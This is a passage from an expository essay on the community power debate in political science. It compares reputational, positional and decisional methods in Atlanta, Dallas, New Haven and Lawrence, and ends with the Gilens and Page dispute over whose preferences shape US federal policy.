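| Invented example: opposed projects the mayor foresees and drops | Projects proposed | Projects the bank blocks | Projects lost because of the bank |
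|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 of 10 | 32 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 of 10 | 30 | 0 | 10 |

The better the mayor is at guessing which projects the bank will accept, the weaker the bank looks, although the town loses the same ten projects each time. A mayor who guesses perfectly appears to win every contest. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives the example of a president whose perfect record with Congress is no evidence of power over it, because the president submits only bills that Congress will accept.

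Allowing for anticipated reactions can make power look more dispersed, though people often assume it will reveal an elite. Wolfinger observed Mayor Lee of New Haven at work and found him constantly concerned about the next election. If a bank has power because a mayor never proposes projects it would oppose, voters have power for the same reason. In Seattle, businessmen kept quiet because they feared the public. A researcher who could somehow count every anticipated reaction might describe New Haven as more pluralist than Dahl did.

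In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin argues that Dahl's critics were really objecting to one of the six practical measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, the count of proposals that someone successfully started or vetoed. Dahl's concept of power, he says, is broad enough to include the kinds of power they said he missed. If Baldwin is right, a critic can accept Dahl's definition completely and still say that this count missed much of what it covers.

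Baldwin also complains that most of the debate left out what people lose by using their power. Dahl himself had raised the subject in an appendix, where he praised the economist John Harsanyi's work on it. One bank may be able to stop a project with a phone call, while another could do so only by calling in the city's loans and losing its best customer. Both can stop the project, but the second bank will rarely find it worthwhile. A list of people who could get their way if they were willing to accept any loss would therefore overstate their influence in ordinary years.

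### Issues that never come up

In *Two Faces of Power*, published a year after Dahl's book, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962) accepted the pluralists' criticisms of Hunter but argued that the pluralists, too, used assumptions that "predetermine their conclusions". Stone (2006) describes their position as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist, and notes that they did not defend the reputational method.

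Bachrach and Baratz's main point was that people also exercise power by keeping a matter from coming up. A town's values and procedures make some demands easy to raise and others almost impossible, which the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called the "mobilization of bias". In their 1963 article, they say that nondecision-making occurs when force, dominant values, accepted rules or existing power relations effectively prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision.

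In Springdale, a rural town that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman studied, the school administrators had serious grievances. But they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals, so they kept their grievances to themselves. A researcher who read only the minutes would find no conflict over these matters and might conclude that the administrators were satisfied.

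*Two Faces of Power* also identified gaps in Dahl's account of New Haven. Dahl reported that the economic notables mainly wanted to prevent tax increases, and that mayors appointed businessmen to the Board of Finance to reassure them. But he did not examine the board's decisions or their effects on the schools. If the board kept spending low, teachers and parents could have had much influence over how to divide the school budget but very little over its size. Dahl's evidence on schools would look the same whether or not the board kept spending low.

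*Two Faces of Power* also questions Dahl's treatment of the Citizens Action Commission, a group of prominent citizens that supported Lee's redevelopment program. Dahl observed that the commission did not start or veto proposals, and took this as evidence that it had little power. According to the paper, however, the commission might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would oppose.

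Wolfinger replied that Dahl had presented much other evidence that business did not control redevelopment. He also said that by the early 1960s the commission was reputed in New Haven to be under the mayor's control, although he had spent a decade telling sociologists not to trust reputations. He also pointed to the size of the program. In 1966, New Haven scored about $790 per resident on a measure of urban renewal based on federal grants, compared with an average of about $54 for all cities. That is hard to reconcile with the view that Mayor Lee was timid. But downtown business stood to gain from much of the rebuilding, so Lee could have been ambitious without ever opposing it. To find out who was in charge, a researcher would need to examine a plan that Lee wanted and business disliked.

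### Shaping what people want

The school administrators in Springdale knew what they wanted, but Steven Lukes, a political theorist, argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that powerful people can prevent grievances from forming at all by influencing what others believe and prefer. They may do this without intending it or even being aware of it. Nobody then makes a demand or suppresses one, so researchers will find nothing by studying decisions or searching for nondecisions.

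Dahl granted in 1958 that an elite might influence people's opinions so much that a "false consensus" would exist. He thought a researcher would still need to confirm this by examining concrete cases of key decisions, but if the consensus is complete, there may be no such cases.

Lukes's argument raises the question of how an observer could know that people's preferences are not really their own. One of his examples came from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with dirty air. Baldwin objects that Lukes repeatedly assumes there was no trade-off between pollution and unemployment. A steelworker who expects a cleaner mill to employ fewer people might prefer the smoke without anyone having manipulated him. In his 2005 second edition, Lukes conceded that he had been wrong to treat a person's interests as unitary, since people want conflicting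 things.

Lukes also conceded that his book had addressed a fairly narrow question, how powerful people secure the compliance of those they dominate. This question presupposes domination. Someone who already knows that a town has an elite can use Lukes's theory to explain why the residents do not object, but cannot then use their silence as evidence that the elite exists.

In some places, an investigator can learn more by winning people's trust. James C. Scott (not the John Scott who prefers the positional method) studied slavery, serfdom and caste. He argued in 1990 that subordinate people often only pretend to consent, and that they complain and resist in small ways when away from their superiors. Evidence of private complaints would show that public agreement was false. A lack of such evidence would be harder to interpret, because people might be content or might have adjusted their hopes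 to what seemed possible.

According to Baldwin, Lukes in 1974 defended the pluralists against the charge that their method settled their conclusions in advance. There is a good case for this defense, since a researcher who traces decisions can find an elite if the same group keeps winning. The method has a narrower weakness, which is that researchers using it cannot distinguish a town where people have few complaints from one where they have learned not to make them.

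### Can anyone test for silent power?

In 1968, Merelman replied to what he called the "neo-elitists" by appealing to the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific theory must be open to disproof. Suppose business wins a dispute, and a critic calls this domination. If business later loses, the critic can say the issue was safe for business to lose, and if no dispute occurs, the critic can say business suppressed it. No possible record of events would then count against the claim that an elite rules.

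Merelman also suggested where to look for evidence of anticipated reactions. People who give way in advance must have some reason to expect trouble, and he thought the most reliable guide to their expectations was past and present demonstrations of power. A researcher who suspects that a mayor is afraid of the bank should therefore look for an occasion when the bank defeated a mayor. This advice is useful, but finding no such occasion does not settle the question, because a mayor may have learned caution from what happened in another town. *Two Faces of Power* also describes a form of domination in which nobody has ever seriously challenged the dominant group, so even its members may be unaware of their dominance.

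Wolfinger's criticism was more practical. He argued that research on nondecisions rests on unrealistic assumptions about politics, that it needs data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the available data don't support sensible conclusions about who has power. His best evidence was *Power and Poverty* (1970), the book in which Bachrach and Baratz applied their ideas to Baltimore.

*Power and Poverty* defines a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger observed that by this definition, decision-makers seem to produce a nondecision every time they win. The book's examples from Baltimore included conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and the main business association's support for racial integration, which counted because it widened the gap between middle-class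 and militant Black residents. If conservative and liberal appointments are both nondecisions, a researcher cannot use the term to tell which side is keeping issues off the agenda. Wolfinger also found that Bachrach and Baratz had surveyed Baltimore residents but said almost nothing about the results.

He added that people may stay silent even when no one is silencing them. As the economist Mancur Olson argued, one person's effort usually makes little difference to the outcome of a collective campaign, so it can be rational to leave the work to others. Ten thousand residents might all want cleaner air while each waits for someone else to organize.

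Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of this criticism in 1963. They admitted that nobody can see a nondecision, but said a researcher can observe the grievance and the rules or values that stand in its way. They also conceded that their approach was less workable than Dahl's. Frederick Frey, who described himself as a noncombatant, thought this could be made into a proper test. His *Comment* (1971) divides the research into two phases. The researcher first gives reasons to expect that certain people would try to influence a matter, and then looks for whatever prevented them from trying.

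The expectation can come from a theory of how people behave or from a comparison with similar places. Suppose residents have demanded smoke controls in eight of ten steel towns. The researcher then has to explain why residents of the other two have not. In one, the researcher finds that the mill fired two men who circulated a petition and that the newspaper refused to print letters about smoke. In the other, a new furnace has made the air much cleaner. Frey's procedure would support a claim of suppression in the first town and reject it in the second, which answers Merelman's complaint that nothing could count against such a claim.

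The method is weakest when the same pressure operates everywhere. If mills had intimidated residents in all ten towns, few residents anywhere would have demanded smoke controls, and their silence would look normal. The researcher would then have to rely on a theory of what people should want, which brings back the problem with Lukes's steelworkers. Frey's approach also requires researchers to investigate things that did not happen, on top of the already laborious work of reconstructing decisions.

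### What would show that a method is wrong

Some of the dispute may have been only about words, as Presthus suspected. If two researchers agree that eight people made most of the decisions, but only one calls them an elite, they can settle the matter by reporting the number. The number does not help if they disagree about who made the decisions, as when one names eight bankers and the other names the mayor and his staff.

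Even a careful comparison of the names may not show which method is at fault. Suppose researchers score the same people by reputation and by their part in decisions, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.32. If the errors in the two methods are unrelated, this correlation is the product of three others: the correlation between the reputation scores and the kind of power they measure, the correlation between the decision scores and the kind of power they measure, and the correlation between those two kinds of power.

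| Invented explanation | Reputation scores with what they measure | Decision scores with what they measure | The two kinds of power with each other | Reputation scores with decision scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation is a poor measure | 0.36 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Decisions are a poor measure | 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Both are good measures of different things | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

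The pluralists, Hunter's defenders and those who think both methods are sound can all explain the same result, but repeating each method gives more information. If reputation is a poor measure because informants make random mistakes, scores from two separate panels of judges will correlate at only 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.13. If reputation is as good a measure as the last row supposes, the scores will correlate at 0.64. D'Antonio and Erickson's finding that the method is highly reliable is therefore evidence against random error.

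Even if the panels agree only because they share the same mistaken beliefs, the method consistently measures something, presumably people's general standing in the town. The pluralist and Gamson could then agree about what the nominations measure and disagree only about whether to call it power. Further correlations between the two methods would not settle that disagreement.

A finding is more fairly called an artifact of its method when the researcher claims more than the method measured, even if the underlying facts are right. Hunter could conclude from his nominations that Atlantans regarded certain businessmen as leaders, but he needed his other evidence to conclude that they made the city's policy. Dahl could conclude from his cases that few notables won or lost in the decisions he traced, but not that business had no effect on which proposals Lee considered.

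To say that one method gives the wrong answer about power, a researcher needs a standard that does not depend on either method. One possible standard is success in later conflicts. If reputed leaders usually win them, their reputations were a sign of real capacity. The businessmen Miller studied in Seattle did badly by this standard. But the standard favors the decisional method because it counts only open victories as power. It also has to account for how leaders choose their conflicts, since a powerful person who takes on only hard ones may lose more often than a weak person who avoids them.

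Another standard is who benefits from what a town does. This could reveal the influence of people who never appear in the record. Bachrach and Baratz recommended studying it, although Wolfinger complained that they gave no figures on who benefited in Baltimore. Benefits are also an uncertain guide, because people can gain from a decision they did not influence. If the city builds a park because the mayor wants votes from the other side of town, the owner of the house next to the park may gain more than anyone.

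## What happens when several methods are used in the same town

A researcher can learn from comparing two methods without first proving that either measures real power. If the researcher applies both to the same town in the same years, the town's size, age and form of government cannot explain a difference in the findings. Researchers began making such comparisons in the early 1960s. In *Locating leaders in local communities*, Freeman, Fararo and Bloomberg (1963) compared several ways of finding leaders in Syracuse, New York. In the same year, Thometz published a study of Dallas that used reputations, formal posts and decisions together.

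Two methods can agree on the names of leaders and still support different descriptions of how power is arranged. Suppose a study of decisions lists 200 participants, a study of reputations lists 40 leaders, and 30 people are on both lists. Three-quarters of the reputed leaders took part in decisions, so their reputations look well founded. But those 30 people are only 15 percent of the participants, and a pluralist can fairly cite the other 170 as evidence that power is dispersed. An elite finding also depends on whether the 30 worked together and whether each was active in one issue area or in all of them, which neither percentage measures.

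### Small communities and Dallas

In 1964 L. Vaughn Blankenship compared the reputational and decisional methods in two small communities in New York State. He reported "considerable overlap" between the results, as Rice quotes him, and in that sense he thought the leadership was homogeneous. Rice concludes that researchers who use two or more methods get similar results, and that the elitists and pluralists may have been observing much the same thing. Two small communities are weak evidence for such a general claim. A small place has few banks and law offices and perhaps one school board, so almost any method will identify the same few people, while the results could differ more in a city.

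Robert Presthus also published a study of two small New York communities in 1964. If they were the same two that Blankenship studied, the two sets of results should not count as independent evidence. According to Given and Mitchell, Presthus asked how many dimensions power had in each place. One dimension would correspond to a monolithic structure and several to a pluralist one, so his scheme allowed for either finding. He traced decisions and still reported control by a few people.

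Given and Mitchell's own study in rural Ohio compared reputations with posts. In Riverview, all six people with a general reputation for influence held a post in a local bank, a business or the hospital, and four held more than one. Reputation and position went together there, but Given and Mitchell started with the six reputed leaders and then looked for their posts. If they had started with every bank director and board member in Riverview, they might have found many whom nobody had named as influential.

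Guseman and Hall (1977), in *Identification of Minority Community Leadership for Involvement in Transportation Project Planning*, reviewed the literature for Texas highway planners, who needed to know whom to consult before building in a minority neighborhood. They concluded that the three methods usually do not identify exactly the same people, but normally agree to a large extent on the top leaders. If so, a researcher who compares the first ten names from each method will find more agreement than one who compares the first hundred.

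When different methods identify the same top leaders, a planner who wants to know whom to contact can usually rely on just one method, as Guseman and Hall advise. A researcher measuring the concentration of power also needs the methods to agree on less powerful people, because concentration depends on them too.

Guseman and Hall also interviewed 70 residents and 20 activists in a Black neighborhood of a large Texas city, where the state planned to widen a freeway. The interviews covered whom residents considered influential and what the activists had done. They found that leadership was fairly diffuse and that few people led on matters in general, which they attributed to the neighborhood's close ties with decision-makers in the wider city. Asking people to name their leaders evidently does not always lead researchers to find an elite, at least when they ask ordinary residents as well as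 prominent ones.

Thometz's Dallas study is a better test than the studies of small communities because it used all three methods in a big city. Domhoff reports that the methods led to the same conclusion, but not how much their lists of names overlapped. All three could point to a business elite while identifying different businessmen.

By his account, the pluralists replied that Southern cities were unique, especially Atlanta and Dallas. But if Dallas had an unusual power structure and all three methods detected it, then the reputational method worked there, and the contrast with New Haven came at least partly from the cities. A pluralist who takes this position can no longer dismiss every elite finding as an artifact of asking for names. Hunter did get similar results in Salem, Massachusetts, as Domhoff points out, but he used reputations there too, so we can't tell from Salem how much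 of the result came from the method and how much from the town.

### Jennings in Atlanta

M. Kent Jennings's *Community Influentials* (1964) is a restudy of Atlanta. Jennings collected nominations, as Hunter had, and also examined who took part in several issue areas. Rice counts the study as a pluralist finding, while Domhoff counts it as a complete vindication of Hunter.

The overlap in names supports Domhoff. Jennings's main study produced 57 of the 59 names from his pilot study, and they included 23 of the top 27 people in Hunter's study several years earlier. The 85 percent match with Hunter's list is impressive, since some of Hunter's leaders could have retired or died in the meantime. But both figures compare one set of nominations with another, so they would look the same if Atlantans had kept sharing a mistaken belief about who ran the city.

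Comparing the methods requires checking whether the people reputed to be influential also influenced decisions. Jennings concluded that most of them had done so in at least one issue area. Those with the strongest reputations made more deliberate efforts to exert influence than those whom informants rated lower, and they appeared to have more of it. Jennings thought the reputational method measured more than respect, popularity or social status. He judged it less reliable than its supporters claimed but not "so misleading as its attackers insist".

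This is hard to reconcile with Wolfinger's statement that the method's findings were never confirmed, because Jennings, a political scientist whom Domhoff counts among the pluralists, confirmed a good part of them. But influence in "one or more" areas does not settle the main disagreement. If most of Atlanta's reputed leaders were active in a single area, they resembled the specialists Dahl described in New Haven, but if most were active in several, they were closer to an elite. Jennings's conclusion also concerns the share of reputed leaders who influenced decisions, and a pluralist would want to know what share of the people who influenced decisions had no such reputation.

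Jennings also made a comparison with people he called "economic dominants". Domhoff describes them as local manufacturers and managers of national corporations' branch plants whom the reputational method did not identify. This is some of the best support for a pluralist reading, because if the heads of large factories were not among the influential, then economic resources and political influence belonged to different people.

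Domhoff replies that Jennings was looking for the wrong businessmen. The owners of a factory that sells to the whole country have little reason to care who runs Atlanta, while the owners of downtown land, banks and department stores gain directly when the city grows. Domhoff takes this argument from the sociologist Harvey Molotch, who called these local owners and their allies a growth coalition. Jennings's results fit his argument fairly well. The economic dominants who did have reputations for influence came mostly from locally owned, non-manufacturing firms in the central business district that sold mainly to local customers.

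The occupations of Jennings's influentials also suggest a business group, though less clearly than Domhoff would like. About 30 percent were in commerce, 15 percent in finance, 15 percent in manufacturing, and 34 percent in the professions and public administration. Since 30 percent of the group had legal training, some of the professionals were probably corporate lawyers. The group also included two Black members, a labor leader, and one woman, who was the superintendent of schools. Domhoff suspects that the great majority belonged to the growth coalition, and he asked Jennings for their names to check this. Jennings declined. Domhoff regards the refusal as defensiveness, but a promise of confidentiality to the interviewees would also explain it.

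In Atlanta, measures of reputation and participation in decisions agreed reasonably well. Whether measures of position agreed with them depended on which posts the researcher counted. Counting factory heads suggests that business was not especially influential, while counting downtown bankers and merchants suggests that it was.

How readers interpret Jennings also depends on what they think Hunter claimed. Those who think Hunter described a single group running everything will read Jennings as a refutation, because he found influential people who were active in some areas and not necessarily in others. Those who remember Hunter's separate business crowds can read Jennings as confirming him. Rice and Domhoff can therefore disagree about what Jennings found without either misreporting his results.

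### Stone in Atlanta

Clarence Stone, another political scientist, designed his study of Atlanta with the quarrel between Hunter and Dahl in mind. In a 1976 book, he traced particular decisions in the city's urban renewal program, as Dahl might have done. By Domhoff's account of the book, downtown business achieved nearly all of its major aims from 1954 to 1962. Its one partial defeat came when a middle-income white neighborhood blocked sites for low-income housing. Business leaders had agreed to that housing in exchange for Black leaders' support, so the defeat hurt Black residents far more than it hurt business leaders.

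Between 1962 and 1969 business obtained land for a stadium, a civic center and the expansion of a downtown university. It also quietly vetoed neighborhoods' repeated requests for public housing. Stone saw these vetoes because he followed the requests as well as the projects that went ahead. A researcher who studied only the city's best-known projects would have missed them.

Stone's finding also depended on how long a period he studied. Black residents held demonstrations, and early in 1966 a neighborhood group saved half of its area from clearance. That September there was disorder in two other Black neighborhoods. In November the mayor announced a goal of 17,000 new homes for people with low and moderate incomes, 9,800 of them within two years. If Stone had stopped at the end of 1966, his study would have strongly supported the pluralist view, because it would have shown organized citizens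 forcing the city to change its policy. But he followed events further and found that only a few thousand of the homes were built. City officials blamed opposition from neighborhoods, but Stone gave more weight to the lack of support from business, whose leaders wanted low-income housing outside the city.

In Atlanta, a political scientist traced decisions and found that business dominated, although political scientists using this method usually found that power was dispersed. However, he studied the program in which downtown business had the most at stake. The program was important, since expressways, urban renewal and new downtown buildings displaced one in seven Atlantans between 1956 and 1966. But a history of urban renewal cannot establish who controlled the schools, so it cannot show by itself that an elite ran the whole city.

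Stone returned to Atlanta for *Regime Politics* (1989), which followed the city into the 1980s. By then Black politicians had won the mayor's office and seats on the council, but according to Domhoff this had little effect on the growth coalition. Stone argued that this was because a city government is too weak to govern alone and has to form a lasting partnership, or regime, with private groups that have the resources it lacks. Downtown business was the obvious partner in Atlanta.

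Scholars disagree about which side this work supports. Domhoff, in *The Shortcomings of Rival Urban Theories*, says that Stone's two Atlanta studies support Hunter and refute Dahl. Schumaker places *Regime Politics* within a revised pluralist tradition, because Stone treats officials as people with their own ideas of the common good, who recruit private partners to get things done. As with Jennings, the dispute is about whether a mayor is sharing power with the bankers or carrying out their wishes when each needs the other, rather than about who was involved.

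### Domhoff in New Haven

In his restudy of New Haven, first published in 1978, Domhoff looked for an elite where Dahl had found pluralism. The order was usually the reverse. In Atlanta, the first researcher found an elite and a later one was supposed to have found pluralism.

Domhoff had sources that Dahl had not used, including the minutes of the Chamber of Commerce, the records of the City Plan Commission and the Redevelopment Agency, and the membership lists of three social clubs. He also interviewed people who had worked on urban renewal. Although Dahl had good reason to expect a hostile book, he gave Domhoff the transcripts of the original interviews from the 1950s.

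Domhoff first used the club lists to challenge Dahl's claim that the social and economic elites were mostly different people. By Dahl's debutante-ball test, only 10 percent of the economic notables belonged to the social elite. Domhoff used membership in the three clubs as the test instead and found that 43 percent of the same notables belonged. The two figures differ only because the definition of the social elite changed.

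Part of this increase was bound to happen because Domhoff's list was longer. His definition took in about 1,350 families, nearly six times as many as Dahl's 231. Still, those families made up only about 0.8 percent of the county's population, so businessmen were greatly over-represented among them. Dahl's 10 percent and Domhoff's 43 percent both show that money and social standing were connected, but that many people had one without the other.

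Domhoff's more important challenge concerned who was behind urban renewal. Dahl credited Mayor Lee, who took office in 1954, and said Lee had to coax a reluctant business community into supporting the program. Domhoff found that business leaders had been planning for it since the early 1940s. In 1944 a prominent local architect proposed clearing the housing from the Oak Street area, next to downtown, and using the land for business, highways, professional buildings and housing for Yale's graduate students and the hospital's staff. Ten years later, Domhoff says, the city's first renewal project carried out these recommendations exactly. Representatives of Yale and the Redevelopment Agency met in October 1951, two years before Lee was elected mayor.

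The Chamber's minutes from November 1953 are Domhoff's best evidence. A week after Lee's election, the Chamber's leaders decided to ask the new mayor for a meeting, where they would explain the whole program and urge him to act. They gave him lunch at the New Haven Lawn Club on November 19, and he said he agreed entirely. Because the minutes were written at the time and not for sociologists, they are better evidence of what business leaders wanted in 1953 than anyone's memory in 1957. They also probably reflect more than the views of small shopkeepers, since the Chamber shared many directors with the city's main business network, as Domhoff mapped it.

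Some of the evidence was already in Dahl's files. A Chamber leader told him that business had contributed its own ten-point program and that Lee "took the ball and has been throwing it ever since". The president of Yale said the Oak Street project would have failed if the university had not offered to bid for the land, because federal rules required a firm bid from a private buyer.

Domhoff thinks Dahl missed the significance of this because he relied on his main informants, Lee and Lee's chief aide, Edward Logue, who had good reason to begin the story with themselves. Legally Sociable's *"Who Governs" the city?* quotes Domhoff as saying that Dahl should never have done a study based on interviews. The pluralists had made much the same complaint about Hunter.

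Dahl's own count of the people involved in urban renewal could support either side. Social and economic notables took part 27 times as often as chance would predict, but they made up only 10 percent of the participants. Most of them served on the Citizens Action Commission, which Dahl considered a rubber stamp. Ten of its 18 original members also belonged to the Chamber of Commerce. Domhoff agrees that the commission was mainly for public relations, so he does not take its passivity as a sign that business was weak.

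He also disputes that Lee's skill explains the size of the program. By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 per resident in renewal grants, while Newark, the next highest city, had received $453. Domhoff gives most of the credit to Yale, and especially to Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee and United States senator whose committee oversaw the program. He notes that Connecticut would have ranked second among the states even without New Haven, at $132 per person, and concludes that a statewide influence must have been at work. This is a good argument for Bush's importance, but New Haven still received nearly eight times the average for the rest of the state. That comparison is a little unfair, since many small towns probably had no renewal program, but a senator's help to all of Connecticut cannot by itself explain why one city did so much better than the others. Yale's presence or Lee's skill might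 explain the difference.

Domhoff is less convincing on the Oak Street site, where Yale did not get to build. A local developer and his partners complained to federal administrators that the bidding was rigged, and they won the project. Domhoff treats this as a quarrel within the power structure because the developer also belonged to the growth coalition. He may be right, but the theory is hard to test if a defeat for one of the city's most powerful institutions does not count against it. Merelman had made the same complaint about Dahl's earlier critics.

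### The pluralist reply

Domhoff, who is unsympathetic to the pluralists, is the main source for their response. He says that Dahl answered him in 1979 partly by accusing him of leaving Jews and Italian Americans out of the social elite. Domhoff replied that the clubs had excluded them and he had merely recorded it. He is surely right that the clubs were to blame. But Dahl could reasonably have pointed out that a Jewish banker whom the Lawn Club would not admit had wealth without social standing, and that his theory of dispersed inequalities was about people in that position. Domhoff wanted to drop many such people from the list of economic notables because they owned small businesses. Dropping them would have made the social and economic elites look more alike.

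Nelson Polsby, Dahl's former student, published a rebuttal in 1980. Douglas Rae, a later Yale scholar, deplored what urban renewal had done to the poor but, according to Domhoff, still thought Dahl had correctly described how it came about. Domhoff also says that the political scientist Paul Peterson repeated the story of Lee's initiative in *City Limits* (1981) as if nobody had questioned it.

*Who Governs?* already contains the best reply. Dahl knew that New Haven had plans before 1954, but he thought they had not been carried out because they were expensive, the city had no political process for reaching agreement on them, and the officials then in power saw little to gain. Many cities have plans they never use. Domhoff answers that the planners were waiting for things nobody in New Haven controlled, including a route for the state turnpike, a court ruling that urban renewal was constitutional,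 and a more generous federal law, which Congress passed in 1954.

Domhoff also admits that the minutes do not prove that the Chamber caused the program. He accepts that business leaders could not unite the landowners and shopkeepers, and that most of them ended up on the sidelines while Lee and his aides did the work. Business and Yale wanted urban renewal first, and Lee got it built. The two accounts are therefore closer on the facts than their tone suggests.

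Dahl's rule of counting whoever initiated a proposal does not settle whether the Chamber or Lee led urban renewal. The answer depends on whether initiating it means proposing it and pressing for it, as the Chamber did, or getting the city, the state and Washington to act, as Lee did. Lee's career makes their roles harder to separate. He had worked for the Chamber from 1939 to 1942 and then handled public relations for Yale until his election, and as an alderman he had urged the city to set up its planning commission.

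### Lawrence, Kansas

Stone and Domhoff both relied heavily on a single program. Paul Schumaker avoided this in Lawrence, Kansas, by comparing 29 issues from the 1970s and 1980s, including routine matters and some that had never become public issues. His design is decisional, but besides recording who took part, he used interviews and surveys to find out what different kinds of people wanted on each issue, and then checked whose wishes the outcome matched.

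He tested how democratic the results were in three ways. He asked whether policies agreed with the principles that prevailed in the local culture, whether elected representatives made the decisions while remaining responsive to citizens, and whether some groups kept losing to others without a legitimate reason. For the third test, which he called complex equality, he examined conflicts between classes, neighborhoods, races, age groups, and men and women, among others.

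Schumaker found that representatives and citizens had more influence than economic elites, but that when groups were in conflict, the more advantaged side usually won. A researcher who looked only for a small group behind the scenes would have missed the second result, since people can keep winning without belonging to an elite or even knowing one another. Schumaker thought these inequalities had at least arguably legitimate explanations. Some reviewers considered this too kind to the existing order and wondered why he had called the book *Critical Pluralism*. Readers less satisfied with his explanations can still use his results, because he reported who won separately from whether they deserved to.

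A weakness of this approach is that an outcome can match a group's wishes because another group with similar wishes secured it. Schumaker partly addressed this by calculating the relationship between outcomes and each group's preferences with and without statistical controls. He also included a ranking of local notables by reputation, so readers can compare reputations with the record of who got what they wanted.

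### How far the method moves the result

Tracing decisions does not always lead to a pluralist finding, or even to the same finding about the same town. Presthus, Thometz and Stone all used the method, and none of them reported pluralism. Dahl and Domhoff both used it to study how New Haven came to adopt urban renewal, and they reached opposite conclusions about the role of business.

Choices within a method affected findings more than the choice of method did. Domhoff began his account of New Haven in 1941, while Dahl emphasized the years after 1953. Stone would have reached a different conclusion about Atlanta if he had ended his account in 1966. Jennings's view of business depended on whether "economic dominants" meant manufacturers or downtown merchants. A researcher could make any of these choices differently and still be tracing decisions.

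This may explain why the association in the reviews was only moderate. Researchers who used the same method probably tended to choose similar issues, and a reviewer who records only that a study was "decisional" will attribute the effect of that choice to the method. Stone used the decisional method without the usual selection of issues and got a different result.

The evidence for agreement between methods comes mostly from places where agreement was likely. Small communities have few possible leaders, and in Atlanta and Dallas the business elite may have been so conspicuous that any method would have found it. New Haven would be a harder test, but neither Dahl nor Domhoff did a full reputational study there. Dahl's files contain a hint of what one might have found. A lawyer at the Redevelopment Agency told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing in New Haven got done without the First New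 Haven National Bank, which he placed "at the top of the power structure". The assistant noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter. It was only one man's opinion, and Wolfinger remembered people in New Haven saying the mayor controlled the businessmen on the Citizens Action Commission.

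## The same dispute in studies of national influence and democratic decline

In two recent disputes, researchers had large datasets and still reached different conclusions depending on how they measured. One dispute is about whose wishes the United States government follows, and the other is about whether democracy is declining around the world. Most town studies had much less data, often just one researcher's interviews and notes, but these disputes make it doubtful that their findings varied with the method only for that reason.

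### Whose wishes American policy follows

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a particular change in federal policy. Gilens and his assistants estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who represented the economic elite. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change and whether the government adopted it within four years.

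When Gilens and Page tested each group separately, the wishes of average citizens predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64, compared with 0.81 for the affluent. When they put both groups and the interest groups into one regression, the coefficient for the affluent was 0.76, while that for average citizens fell to 0.03. By this estimate, raising support among the affluent from 20 to 80 percent increased a policy's chance of adoption from 18 to 45 percent. The same rise among average citizens left it at about 30 percent. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

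The fall from 0.64 to 0.03 follows from three correlations. The published results imply that adoption correlated at 0.176 with average citizens' support and at 0.221 with the affluent's support. The two groups' support correlated at 0.78. If average citizens had no influence but tended to agree with the affluent, their support would still correlate with adoption at 0.221 × 0.78, or about 0.173. Only the remaining 0.003 counts toward their regression coefficient. Dividing it by 1 − 0.78² gives a standardized coefficient of about 0.01, and the same calculation for the affluent gives 0.21. Both match the published figures, even though this shortcut leaves out interest groups, whose positions had almost no correlation with either group's wishes.

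So a small difference between two weak correlations became a ratio of about twenty to one. If average citizens' support had also correlated with adoption at 0.221, both coefficients would have been 0.12.

### Counting who got their way

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data to count how often each income group got its way. Majorities of the middle and the affluent were on the same side for 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or 89.6 percent. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53 percent) and the middle 87 times (47 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bashir (2015) reported the same 47 percent and contrasted it with Gilens and Page's statement that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organized interests, "they generally lose".

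If the government obeyed only the affluent, average citizens would still get what they wanted about 90 percent of the time, because the two groups wanted the same things that often. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". A high success rate for average citizens over all the policies would therefore not have refuted them. The 185 policies on which the groups disagreed are a better test, since a government that obeyed only the affluent would never side with average citizens on those. Average citizens got their way on nearly half of them, so the popular version of the finding, that the rich always win, is wrong.

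But winning nearly half the time does not show that the middle had equal influence either. Washington adopts few policy changes, and only 60 of the 185 proposed changes went through. The middle opposed change more often than it supported it, so it would have won about 53 percent of the time even if nobody's wishes had mattered. It actually won slightly less often than that.

The counts in the two critiques can be combined to give the adoption rate for each pattern of support.

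| Majorities in favor of the change | Policies | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 616 | 23% |
| Middle only | 78 | 26% |
| Affluent only | 107 | 37% |
| Both groups | 978 | about 40% |

Support from the affluent goes with a rise of about 14 percentage points, whether or not the middle agrees, while support from the middle goes with a rise of only 2 or 3. The critics' own counts therefore show a pattern much like the regression's, even though the two groups won almost equally often. A win rate measures how often a group gets what it wants, while the regression estimates how much the outcome depends on the group's preference.

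The regression also uses evidence that the win rates leave out, from the nine-tenths of cases in which both majorities were on the same side. Branham and colleagues found that even in these cases, policies that the affluent supported more strongly than the middle were about 10 points more likely to pass.

Still, the table is weak evidence that the affluent have more influence. The difference between 37 and 26 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the two groups could have equal influence. The policies are also not all independent. Bashir found that at least nine questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, each counted as a separate victory for the wealthy. If all nine are in the "affluent only" row, counting NAFTA once would lower that row's rate from 37 to 32 percent.

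### How Gilens and Page replied

In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), Gilens repeated the distinction between causing a policy and benefiting from it. He was answering the political scientist Peter Enns, who had argued that policy usually ends up about where people in the middle would want it, whoever is responsible. In a 2016 article on the political science site Good Authority, Gilens and Page answered several critics and maintained that none had undermined their main claims.

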